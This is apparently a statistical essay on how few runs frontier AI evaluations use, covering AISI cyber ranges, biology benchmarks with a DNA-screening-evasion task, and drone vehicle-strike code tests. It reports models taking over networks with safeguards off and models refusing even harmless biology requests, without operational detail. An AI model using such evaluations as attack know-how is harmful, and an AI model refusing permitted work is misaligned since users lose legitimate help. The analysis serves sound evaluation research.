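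The published averages also allow a rough test of significance. Even if the seven unfinished runs all stopped at the same point, the standard deviation of Mythos Preview's ten scores would be about 7 steps, because three of the scores are 32. The standard error of the difference between two averages of ten runs is

√(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10),

where s₁ and s₂ are the two models' standard deviations. A t-test, the standard test for a difference between averages, needs the gap to be about 2.1 standard errors. With s₁ at its minimum of 7, a gap of six steps is significant only if s₂, the standard deviation for Opus 4.6, is below about 6. If Mythos Preview's unfinished runs varied, which they almost certainly did, Opus 4.6 would have to have been more consistent still. The difference could be significant, but readers would need the individual scores to check.

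An average of steps also counts every step equally, although some are harder than others. Runs tend to stop just before a difficult step, and if several of the steps after it are easy, one lucky run can gain many steps at once. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* instead scores progress by grouping the 32 steps into nine milestones. This reduces the influence of small steps but makes the result depend on where the evaluators drew the boundaries. Neither score shows why a model stopped. AISI notes that the model may have lacked the hacking skill for one step or been unable to sustain a long plan.

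### The shaded band is not a confidence interval

AISI's charts for The Last Ones plot the average number of steps against tokens used. The shaded band around each model's line extends from the worst run to the best run at each token budget, though a reader used to scientific charts would probably take it for a confidence interval.

Such a band shows how much the runs vary, whereas a confidence interval shows how precisely they estimate the average. A new run can widen the range between the worst and best results but never narrow it, while a confidence interval usually shrinks as runs accumulate.

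Suppose the scores followed a normal curve. The table gives the typical width of each, in standard deviations of a single run.

| Runs | Worst-to-best band | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.3 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 1.1 |

With ten runs, the band is about twice as wide as the confidence interval for the average, so two models' bands can overlap heavily even when their averages clearly differ. With five runs, the two widths are nearly the same. In AISI's April chart, several models had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and only five beyond that. At that point, the band would typically narrow by a third while the uncertainty about the average more than doubled. Real step counts do not follow a normal curve, so the exact widths will differ, but the band would still narrow as the uncertainty grew.

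The band from worst to best run can still help predict a single run. If runs are independent and no scores are tied, the next run has a 9/11 (82%) chance of landing between the worst and best of the previous ten. A defender who wants to know how far one attack might get could find that more useful than an interval for the average. AISI's post on the newer Mythos checkpoint also has a chart with bootstrap bands, which are easy to confuse with the worst-to-best band. Bootstrap bands do represent sampling uncertainty, and these cover the middle 50% and 95% of resampled results. The line labels matter too, because in AISI's comparison of open and closed models, some lines for The Last Ones show a model's best attempt while the rest show averages.

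### Zero Energy

By the end of 2026 AISI had a harder range, "Zero Energy", which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Unlike The Last Ones, it has no planted way in. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and use an attack path by itself in a network that had passed a security design review.

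AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled and reported the results in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault ended the twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model released in July, failed every time.

Press coverage, including EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), does not report how many attempts Sol had, but the number hardly matters for the comparison with GPT-6.2 Astra. If Sol had only two attempts, the combined record would be 12 successes and two failures. If the models were equally good, the chance that both failures were Sol's would be 1/C(14, 2), or 1 in 91. Doubling this for a two-sided test gives p = 0.02. With 12 attempts by Sol, p would be below one in a million.

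A few runs per model are enough to tell two models apart when one always succeeds and the other always fails. With n runs each, the two-sided p-value of such a result is 2/C(2n, n), which is 0.10 for three runs each, 0.03 for four and 0.008 for five. However, it is hard to know in advance that the separation will be this complete.

The result applies to the conditions of the test. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. Such a limit would affect all of Sol's runs, so repeating them would not reveal it. A configuration error also gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively started with a foothold in the network. An interval does not account for that error because it measures only the variation between runs. In the next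 version, AISI plans to separate runs that start outside the network from those that start inside it.

### What zero successes rule out

To see which success rates remain plausible after a model has failed every run, suppose the true rate is p. Each run fails with probability 1 − p, so n independent runs all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

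(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

At any higher rate, a complete run of failures would have less than a 5% chance. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so np ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n attempts with no successes. This approximation is always too high, and it is poor for very small n.

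| Runs, all failures | Exact 95% upper bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 12 | 22% | 25% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |

The missing count of Sol's attempts matters because its true success rate on Zero Energy was probably below 22% if it had 12 attempts, but could have been above one half if it had three. For Opus 4.6, ten failures on The Last Ones are consistent with any true success rate up to 26%. An evaluator needs 29 failures in a row to bring the upper bound below 10%, and 299 to bring it below 1%.

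These bounds are one-sided, so the whole 5% allowance for error goes to the upper end. This suits a safety question where only a high rate is worrying. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval allows 2.5% at each end, so its upper limit after n failures is roughly 3.7/n (the exact figure for ten runs is 31%). A report should state which convention it uses, because the difference could change a judgement about a borderline model.

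### Two perfect scores

The same reasoning in reverse gives a lower bound for a model that succeeds every time. A model with success rate p will succeed in all n runs with probability pⁿ, and setting this to 0.025 gives the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson interval:

p = 0.025^(1/n).

The lower bound on the success rate is about 74% for GPT-6.2 Astra, with 12 successes, and 72% for GPT-6 Astra, with 11. Either model could therefore fail one time in four on this range and still be consistent with these results. GPT-6 Astra's bound excludes the run that the infrastructure fault ended. If AISI had counted that run as a failure, the bound would have been 62%.

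GPT-6.2 Astra's bound is slightly higher because it had one extra run, not because it performed better. Both observed rates are 100%, and Newcombe's interval for the difference extends from about −24 to 26 percentage points. More runs would narrow the interval, but if both true rates are near 100%, no realistic number of runs will be enough to rank the models by completion.

AISI had already met this problem on its narrower tasks, where it estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human experts' working time) that the model completes 80% of the time. Only six tasks take experts eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six in every run. Its success rate never fell far enough to show where its limit was, so the upper error bar on its time horizon was very large. AISI caps each attempt at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, success rates are too high to calculate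 a time horizon. The cap makes models comparable with each other but understates what each can do.

On Zero Energy, the Astra models differ more in time and cost than in success. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Constantin, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. This is good reason to think the newer model is faster, but medians do not show how much the two sets of times overlap. GPT-6.2 Astra's runs varied widely, and the fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes, about a third of the median. With all 23 times, an analyst could apply a rank test, which puts the times in order and checks whether one model's tend to be shorter.

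Several headlines used the fastest run instead, including Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). The fastest of 12 times is a poor way to compare models because it tends to fall with more runs, even if the model stays the same. It also overstates typical speed by a factor of three. Some coverage compared the five hours with the five months AISI spent building the range, but, as Thesis9 points out, building a test and passing it are different tasks.

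### When one success is enough

Some people responsible for AI risk would consider much of this beside the point. They would argue that breaking into a hardened network once proves a model can do it, however many other runs failed, and that waiting for a narrower interval only delays the response.

OpenAI's own rules partly take this form. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can devise and carry out a new attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. Because "can" sets no minimum success rate, one genuine success would largely satisfy this definition. AISI thinks the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models, and one success by each model would have given it much the same grounds. However, a model can also qualify by exploiting previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", which one success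 on one network could not establish.

A success in these tests is also stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. AISI calls its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling" because a success shows that the model has at least that much ability, while a failure may only reflect too small a budget or poor prompting. It would be a serious mistake to treat one success in ten as a failure because the interval around the success rate is wide.

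However, the quality of the one success matters more than the number of runs. Someone has to check that the model reached the goal without outside help or an unintended shortcut. Because of Zero Energy's configuration error, its successes show only that the models can take over the network from an assumed foothold. They don't show whether the models could have gained that foothold themselves, and 23 successes with the same error are no better than one in that respect.

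Attackers can retry, which is another reason to act on a single success. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five runs) of 83%. But Mythos Preview's three successes in ten runs give a Wilson interval of 11% to 60% for its success rate, which puts its pass@5 between about 44% and 99%. The calculation also assumes that a failed attempt costs the attacker only money. AISI's ranges have no penalty for setting off alerts and no security team responding to them. In a defended company, an early failure might end the campaign, so pass@1 would be more relevant.

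After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told organisations that risk assessments from 2025 or earlier were probably out of date, as 陈 (2026) reported in *OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题”* for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. An existence proof is enough to justify that advice, since a new assessment costs little compared with a successful attack. The NCSC also warned that openly available models would probably have similar abilities by 2027, because they usually trail the best models by four to six months. That forecast needs more than an existence proof, because it depends on deciding which older model a new one equals, and AISI's answer varies with the test. GLM-5.2 performed like a model released four months earlier on the narrow tasks, but like one released nearly seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than tasks.

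## Ten runs of laboratory-robot code, with refusals

AISI disabled the safeguards on the models it ran through Zero Energy, so each completed run was a success or a failure. If evaluators leave the safeguards on, a run can also end in a refusal, where the model or a filter around it declines the task. Refusals are common in biology tests and can leave an evaluator with half the planned runs or none.

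ABC-Bench, by Liu and colleagues, has three tasks. In one, the model writes the robot script, which joins pieces of DNA by a routine method called Gibson assembly. In Fragment Design, the model designs short pieces of DNA that a supplier can make and a laboratory can join into a given sequence. Screening Evasion tests whether a model can get a sequence past the safety checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Liu and colleagues withhold the prompt for that task.

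On the robot task, the model gets a description of the robot and reagents and the manual for a commercial kit. It can search the web and try its script in a simulator before submitting it. A program then grades the script and gives partial credit. A full score of 1 requires correct volumes, equipment, transfers and incubation, according to SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*. Liu and colleagues ran eight models ten times each.

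| | Average score on the robot task ± standard error | Runs refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 1.00 ± 0.00 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.93 ± 0.04 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.73 ± 0.12 | 10% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.73 ± 0.11 | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.57 ± 0.13 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 ± 0.14 | 0% |
| Nine human experts | 0.20 ± 0.09 | – |

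### From average scores to counts

Two models scored 1.00 over ten runs. Those runs could have produced as many as a hundred scripts, because an ABC-Bench task can contain up to ten variants of the prompt or of details such as the DNA sequence. The results would not all be independent, because attempts at the same variant share its difficulty.

The published figures suggest that the robot task has only one variant. Liu and colleagues print a single prompt for it, and Claude Sonnet 4's standard error is too large for a hundred scripts. Scores between 0 and 1 that average 0.51 can have a standard error of 0.14 only if there are about 14 of them or fewer. (On Fragment Design, refusal rates such as 1% and 58% imply about a hundred samples per model.) The two perfect scores are therefore consistent with ten successes in ten runs, if success means a flawless script.

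The other averages don't show how many scripts were flawless. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.90 but wrote at most five flawless scripts. Its ten scripts lost a total of one point. If six had been flawless, the other four would have lost an average of 0.25 each, and the standard error would have been at least 0.04 instead of 0.03. By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 could have written as many as four flawless scripts. The two models may therefore have produced equal numbers of scripts that a laboratory could use without correction, although their averages differ by 0.39.

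A laboratory would probably care more about the number of flawless scripts, since one wrong volume can ruin a reaction. Even if Claude Opus 4.6 wrote five, the most it could have, Fisher's test against ten out of ten gives p = 0.03. The older Claude Opus 4 could have written up to eight, which gives p = 0.47. The order of the models lower in the table means little. For example, Kimi K2.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4 by 22 points, but the standard error of that difference is 18.

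### The bootstrap at a perfect score

Liu and colleagues compute 95% confidence intervals for their averages with the BCa bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs and adjusts the ends of each interval to correct for bias and skew.

If all ten runs scored 1, every bootstrap sample consists of ten 1s and averages 1. The interval has no width, and there is no skew for BCa to correct. Drawing more bootstrap samples doesn't help, because the bootstrap can only reuse observed results, and none of the runs failed. Ten scores of 0 cause the same problem.

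A model that writes a flawless script 93% of the time will write ten in a row in almost half of ten-run trials. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for ten successes in ten is 69%. This is also a safe lower bound for the model's average score, because a flawed script can't score below zero.

In Arawjo's simulations with 15 pass/fail results, nominal 95% BCa intervals contained the true rate only 68% of the time, compared with 96% for Wilson and 99% for Clopper–Pearson. With continuous scores, BCa coverage was 87%. Using the bootstrap is therefore a less serious mistake for Claude Opus 4's 0.93 than for the two perfect scores. For continuous scores, Arawjo recommends a t-interval computed on a transformed scale, which keeps it between 0 and 1, or Clopper–Pearson when the t-interval would have no width.

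Evaluators need a harder task to separate two models that both score 1.00. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* that many tasks in such benchmarks no longer give useful information, and that recent gains are concentrated in the difficult tasks.

### Three assemblies in a real laboratory

A simulator can't show whether DNA would assemble. In June 2025, the ABC-Bench team had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write scripts for a real robot. A person gave the model the kit's instructions, the reagent locations and webcam photographs of the robot's deck. When a script failed to compile, the person gave the model the error message, and it usually fixed the fault in one try. Once the script compiled, the robot ran it without further changes. Sequencing confirmed the correct DNA in all three experiments.

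The Clopper–Pearson lower bound for three successes in three attempts is 29%. A model that succeeded half the time would get all three right one time in eight, but a model with a 10% success rate would do so only one time in a thousand, so the result is good evidence that the successes were not flukes.

The experiments also support the benchmark. The grading program checks only the features its designers thought important, and they might have missed something that matters in the laboratory. Three working assemblies make that less likely, which more simulated runs could not do. They don't show how well the simulated score predicts laboratory results, because every script run on the robot worked. To find that out, the team would also have to run scripts that scored badly.

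The success rates in the laboratory and the simulator are not comparable either. The model did better on the real robot, and Liu and colleagues suspect this is because it did not always check its own work in the simulator, whereas in the laboratory a person kept returning errors until the script compiled. The laboratory success rate therefore measures the model with that person's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* studied the separate question of how much such a model helps a person at the bench, in a randomised trial of 153 novices.

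### Refusals and the denominator

Liu and colleagues count a sample as refused if the provider's system returned a refusal error, or if the model cited safety concerns and submitted no answer or only part of one. They used a language model to search the transcripts for the second kind of refusal. They exclude refused samples from the average, so the number of samples behind each score can differ between models.

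How refusals are counted hardly matters on the robot task. GPT-5.4 refused one of its ten runs, so its score of 0.73 is an average over the other nine. Counting the refusal as a zero would lower the score to 0.66 and break its tie with Kimi K2.5.

On Fragment Design, the leading model depends on how refusals are scored. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 58% of the samples and scored a perfect 1.00 on the rest, while Claude Sonnet 4 refused none and averaged 0.96. Claude Opus 4.6 leads if refusals are excluded, but if they count as zeros, its average falls to 0.42 and Claude Sonnet 4 leads.

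| Fragment Design | Refused | Refusals excluded | Refusals as zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 0.35 |

Excluding refusals estimates what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. A developer needs that estimate to decide how strong the safeguards must be, since somebody may get around them. Counting refusals as failures estimates what a user can get from the product. This second estimate is useful to a laboratory choosing a model, and for assessing the risk from people who would give up after a refusal. It can suddenly go out of date, because a provider can change a filter without changing the model.

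The estimate of ability depends on the assumption that the model would have done as well on the samples it refused as on those it answered. Claude Opus 4.6 may have refused the harder sequences, in which case its perfect average overstates its ability. Without the assumption, its average over all the samples could be anywhere from 0.42 to 1.00. More runs would not narrow that range, because it comes from the refusals rather than from chance variation. It would be fairer to compare the two Claude models only on the sequences that both answered, but if Claude Opus 4.6 answered the same four sequences every time and refused the others, that comparison would cover only four sequences.

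Whether a user can get code by retrying depends on whether refusals are random. If each request had an independent 58% chance of refusal, five requests in a row would all be refused only about 7% of the time, so retrying would usually work. Retrying would usually fail if refusals depended on the sequence. The published rates pool all the variants, so they are consistent with either case.

Liu and colleagues put an asterisk on scores when a model refused at least half of the samples, and print no score when it refused 90% or more. This is sensible, but summaries of the results can omit these warnings. SecureBio's summary reports Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score on Fragment Design without the refusal rate. Both the summary and the paper state that all tested models outperformed the median human expert on all three tasks. But on Screening Evasion, three of the eight models refused every sample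 and a fourth refused 90%, so the evidence for that task covers only four models.

Testing models with the filters off can reduce the problem. SecureBio had access to versions without the provider's biology filter when it tested a pre-release model in April 2026. Removing the filters requires the developer's cooperation, and the model itself can still refuse.

Evaluators can also use a harmless substitute. In *Frontier LLMs can design functional DNA sequences for benchtop synthesis* (2026), Brady and colleagues at the research organisation RAND asked eight models to design DNA for a harmless fluorescent protein and for an influenza gene. Four models refused every influenza request. Two of those four, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, reliably passed every check on the harmless protein, so an evaluation limited to influenza would have left two of the strongest models without a score. Two other models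 refused even the harmless request about half the time. Brady and colleagues caution that the refusals do not prove the protection is effective, since the team made no serious attempt to get around the refusals.

Refusal rates belong in their own column because they differ so much between models. Weidener and Brkić (2026), in *RefusalBench*, gave 19 models the same biological research prompts and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusal rates varied by more than 90 percentage points across 52 models on requests that a model should decline. But a yes-or-no count of refusals can also mislead. In RefusalBench, nine of 18 models often hedged on the riskiest prompts and then helped anyway. ABC-Bench would exclude a similar run from the average if the model submitted part of an answer and cited safety concerns.

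### ABLE and the models without scores

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on nine tasks from a dual-use protein design workflow, with ten runs per task. Seven models refused every run of every task: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5, and GPT-5, 5.1 and 5.2.

Fifteen models form 105 pairs, but the eight that answered form only 28, so ABLE doesn't measure relative ability in the other 77. Cai and colleagues name Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro as the strongest performers, which is true among the eight that answered. Claude Sonnet 4 may have placed so high because newer Claude models refused. A missing score is compatible with any level of ability, so it shouldn't be read as zero or as a sign of hidden strength.

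Partial refusals also reverse the ranking here, this time between two tables in the same paper. On a task that involved choosing suitable software, GPT-OSS 120B refused four of ten runs and answered the other six perfectly. Gemini 2.5 Pro refused none and got full marks in eight. GPT-OSS 120B leads 1.00 to 0.85 in the table of average scores, which excludes refusals, but trails 60% to 80% in the table of success rates, which includes all ten runs. Neither lead is close to statistically significant. Fisher's test gives p = 0.50 for six of six against eight of ten, and p = 0.63 for six of ten against eight of ten.

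The table of averages shows "1.00 ± 0.00" for both GPT-OSS 120B, which answered six runs, and Claude Sonnet 4, which answered ten. The exact lower bounds on their success rates are 54% and 69%. On another task, GPT-OSS 120B scored 0.00 ± 0.00 from only three answered runs, which is compatible with a success rate as high as 71%.

Some models also stopped early without citing any safety concern. DeepSeek V3.2 did this in seven of ten runs on the task of generating protein variants. It averaged 0.29 over all ten runs and 0.97 over the three in which it didn't stop early, which would put it above Claude Sonnet 4's 0.86. Cai and colleagues report both figures. The lower one better measures the model as tested, because stopping early is a failure. The higher one suggests how the model might perform if its developer fixed the early stopping, but it comes from only three runs.

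Cai and colleagues also single out Gemini 3 Pro as the only model with at least one perfect run on each of the eight execution tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 had at least one on seven of the eight. On the remaining task, it had no perfect runs in ten, while Gemini 3 Pro had three (p = 0.21). The seven models that refused could not qualify.

### Small groups of human experts

The nine biologists who attempted the ABC-Bench robot task averaged 0.20, with a standard error of 0.09. The 95% t-interval runs from about zero to 0.41, well below the best models' scores. Claude Sonnet 4's lead over the biologists is less certain, at 0.31 with a standard error of 0.17.

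The standard errors for humans and models also measure different things. Each biologist submitted one script, so the human standard error reflects differences between people, while a model's reflects differences between repeated runs of that model.

The two groups also took slightly different tests. The biologists had up to five hours, no AI help, and an older prompt with more hints about the method. Graders corrected the biologists' simple syntax errors before scoring. However, the task rewards programming, and SecureBio reports that the experts fell behind most consistently on coding. Liu and colleagues think the experts could have done better with feedback between tasks. The average of 0.20 describes these nine people under these conditions, and biologists who regularly program such robots might score much higher.

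In ABLE, whether Claude Sonnet 4 outscores experts on the variant-generation task depends on which experts are counted. Eleven people attempted the task and averaged 0.86, the same as the model. The seven with hands-on experience of AI protein design tools averaged 0.94, and the four without it averaged 0.72. Cai and colleagues take this gap as evidence that experience with the tools matters.

One person may account for the gap. The less experienced group averaged 0.72 with a standard error of 0.24, and half of its members got full marks. Those figures imply two perfect scores, one a little below 0.9 and one near zero. Without the lowest score, the group would have averaged about 0.96, slightly more than the experienced group.

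## Drone flight software: 540 launches from 45 trials

The laboratory-robot benchmarks gave each model about ten runs at a task. In its drone tests of September 2026, Anthropic gave each model 540 simulated launches, but these came from only 45 separate attempts to write the software. The effective sample for ranking models is therefore much smaller than 540.

In each attempt, which Anthropic calls a trial, a model writes code that uses a camera to steer a small simulated drone into a vehicle on a road. The model gets 12 launches per trial. After each launch it receives the outcome, the closest distance to the vehicle, the flight record and the camera footage, and it can revise its code before the next. The trials cover nine settings, which differ in how the vehicle moves, how visible it is and what surrounds the road. Each model had five trials, or 60 launches, per setting, for a total of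 45 trials and 540 launches. The score is the strike rate, the share of launches that hit the vehicle. Anthropic tested four of its own Claude models and Kimi K3.

| Strike rate | All nine settings (540 launches) | Parked, highly visible vehicle (60) | Vehicle at road speed (60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 20% | 80% | 47% |
| Mythos Preview | 13% | 70% | 20% |
| Mythos 5 | 10% | 53% | 17% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.6% | 15% | 1.6% |
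| Sonnet 5 | 0.7% | 5% | 0% |

Anthropic's post gives percentages without uncertainty intervals or results for individual trials. Readers can calculate most of the strike counts from the percentages (80% of 60 launches is 48), but Kimi K3's figures are slightly inconsistent. Its rates in the two settings shown imply nine strikes and one strike, and those ten alone are 1.9% of 540 launches, more than its overall rate of 1.6%. No whole number of strikes out of 540 rounds to 1.6% either. The calculations below use overall totals of 108, 70, 54, 9 and 4 strikes. One more strike for Kimi K3 would not change any conclusion.

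### What launches in one trial share

All 12 launches in a trial use versions of the same code, so their results form a cluster, a group of results that share a cause. If a model starts with a poor design and keeps it, all 12 will probably miss, but most will hit if it gets the design right early. A run in the binomial model corresponds to a trial rather than a launch, because each trial is a fresh attempt.

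The uncertainty in Opus 5's strike rate at road speed depends on how its 28 strikes were spread over the five trials. They could have been spread evenly, as 6, 6, 6, 5 and 5. Or Opus 5 could have written excellent code twice, mediocre code once and useless code twice, for 12, 12, 4, 0 and 0 strikes. Both give a strike rate of 47% over 60 launches. A 95% t-interval computed from the five trial rates extends 6 percentage points on each side in the even case and 63 points in the uneven case, where it covers every possible strike rate. The textbook formula for 60 independent launches gives 13 points in both cases.

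The model also develops its code during a trial, so its chance of a strike changes from launch to launch. A model that misses six times and then hits six times scores 50%, the same as a model whose code hits every other time from the start, though the first finishes with much better software. Anthropic chose this scoring so that a model does well only if it finds a working solution early. The strike rate therefore partly measures how quickly a model develops its code, and it can badly understate the final version's reliability. In a separate test of navigation with unreliable GPS, Anthropic avoided this problem by giving each model 12 flights for development and scoring the result on five unseen flights. Those five flights still share one program, so their results are also clustered.

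Learning makes the strike rate less certain when the solution comes at the third launch in one trial and never in another. But if a model always found the solution at its seventh launch, every trial would score exactly six, and the rate would vary less than the binomial model predicts.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, counts a hundred attempts by an expert to draw harmful output from a model as one trial if the expert adapts each attempt to the last. By that rule, each model in the drone evaluation has a sample of 45. The rule suits Kaur's question of whether a whole campaign succeeds or fails, but it is too strict for a strike rate, because 12 launches reveal more about how well a trial went than a single launch does.

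In *AeroGen*, Astu and Simmhan (2026) had models write drone software for five civilian missions, such as surveying a farm and inspecting cables. With the full prompting system, the strongest models succeeded in 25 of 25 runs, five per mission. Each run produced a new program in a single attempt, so the runs are independent attempts at those five missions, and the Clopper–Pearson lower bound on the success rate is 86%. Generalizing to other missions leaves only five clusters, one per mission, and the lower bound for five successes in five is 48%. Astu and Simmhan claim neither bound and treat their rates as descriptions of the conditions they tested.

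### Intraclass correlation and the design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results within a cluster are. For the drone launches, it is the correlation between the results of two launches from the same trial. It is also the share of the total variance that lies between trials. If each trial has its own underlying strike rate, and these rates average p, then

ρ = (variance of the trial rates) / (p(1 − p)).

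When ρ is 0, the launches are independent. If it is 1, all the launches in a trial have the same result, so 12 launches give no more information than one.

To see what ρ does to the uncertainty, write v for the variance of one launch, p(1 − p), and m for the number of launches in a trial. The total number of strikes in m independent launches has variance mv. If the launches are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs adds ρv, and the variance becomes

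mv + m(m − 1)ρv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of launches by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent launches that would estimate the rate equally well. Standard errors grow by the square root of the design effect. With 12 launches per trial:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Effective launches out of 540 |
|---|---|---|
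| 0 | 1 | 540 |
| 0.05 | 1.55 | 348 |
| 0.2 | 3.2 | 169 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 83 |
| 1 | 12 | 45 |

These values of ρ are assumptions, because Anthropic does not report one and the published rates are not enough to calculate it. Other studies give a rough idea of what is plausible. *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated office work, measured 0.48 in a pilot for repeated attempts at the same task. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) found that allowing for clusters multiplied the standard error by 1.88 on a mathematics test that repeats each question in ten languages, which implies a ρ of about 0.28. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives a lower typical range, 0.01 to 0.10, for trials of teaching methods for health professionals.

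None of these figures applies directly to the drone trials. The clusters in ClawsBench and in Miller's example are tasks or questions, so their ρ reflects differences in difficulty, while drone trials in one setting differ mainly in the code the model happened to write. But a range of 0.2 to 0.5 seems reasonable for software that a model revises but rarely replaces. The correlation may also differ between models. Opus 5 changed about 9% of its lines of code per launch while it was still developing a solution, compared with about 25% for Mythos Preview, so successive launches by Opus 5 were probably more similar.

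Extra launches in the same trial soon add very little information. The effective sample size of one cluster can never exceed 1/ρ, as *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) notes for repeated ratings of one item by a model. With ρ at 0.2, the 12 launches in a trial are equivalent to 3.8 independent ones, and doubling them to 24 raises this only to 4.3. Doubling the number of trials would double the effective sample size.

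### Which orderings survive

Some of the published differences are statistically weak even if every launch is independent. The usual large-sample test for two proportions gives p = 0.13 for Mythos Preview's 13% against Mythos 5's 10%. Because these percentages are rounded, 13% of 540 could be 68 to 72 strikes and 10% could be 52 to 56, so the p-value could be as low as 0.06 or as high as 0.25.

Anthropic also reports that Opus 5's strike rate against a moving vehicle fell from 47% (28 of 60 launches) to 30% (18 of 60) when the setting added roadside clutter and changes of speed. The difference has p = 0.06, or 0.09 by Fisher's exact test, and p rises to about 0.3 with ρ at 0.2. Most other models showed no change between these settings, so Opus 5's fall stands out partly because it was the largest. The clutter may well have made the task harder for Opus 5, but ten trials are not enough to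 establish that.

The next table divides each test statistic by the square root of the design effect, using the overall strike rates.

| Comparison | p if launches are independent | p if ρ = 0.2 | p if ρ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 over Sonnet 5 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Opus 5 over Kimi K3 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Mythos Preview over Kimi K3 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Mythos 5 over Kimi K3 | < 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
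| Opus 5 over Mythos 5 | < 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Opus 5 over Mythos Preview | 0.002 | 0.08 | 0.22 |
| Mythos Preview over Mythos 5 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Kimi K3 over Sonnet 5 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.58 |

Opus 5's leads over Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 would remain significant even if ρ were 1 and each trial counted as a single launch. The order of the top three models is much less certain, and with ten pairs to compare, even a p-value just under 0.05 would be weak evidence of a difference.

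In the parked-vehicle setting, a reader can confirm Opus 5's lead over Sonnet 5 without assuming any value of ρ. Opus 5 had 48 strikes and Sonnet 5 had three, each over five trials. If the two models were equally good, any five of the ten trial scores would be equally likely to be Opus 5's, and there are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to choose them. The arrangement least favourable to Opus 5 has four perfect trials and one with no strikes. Only six choices then total 48 or more, because each must include the four perfect trials and any one of the other six. Doubling for a two-sided test gives 12/252, or p = 0.048. Any other arrangement gives the same p-value or a lower one. The same upper limit on p applies to Opus 5's lead over Kimi K3, which had nine strikes.

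### What nine settings add

The calculations in the table are more conservative than necessary because they treat differences between the settings as noise. Every model faced the same nine settings with the same number of launches, so no model gained from an easier mix. For Opus 5, pooling all 45 trials and ignoring the setting would produce a ρ of about 0.4 from the difference between easy and hard settings alone.

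Comparing the models within each setting and then combining the results removes this source of variation. The post assigns all but a few strikes to a setting, so the p-values here are approximate. For the difference between the two Mythos models, p falls to about 0.06 if launches are independent and is about 0.3 if ρ is 0.2. Opus 5's lead over Mythos Preview becomes significant if ρ is 0.2 (p is about 0.02) but not if ρ is 0.5 (about 0.11). Its lead over Mythos 5 is significant in both cases. So Opus 5 is probably better than Mythos 5 in these nine settings, but whether its lead over Mythos Preview is significant depends on the correlation ρ, which Anthropic has not published.

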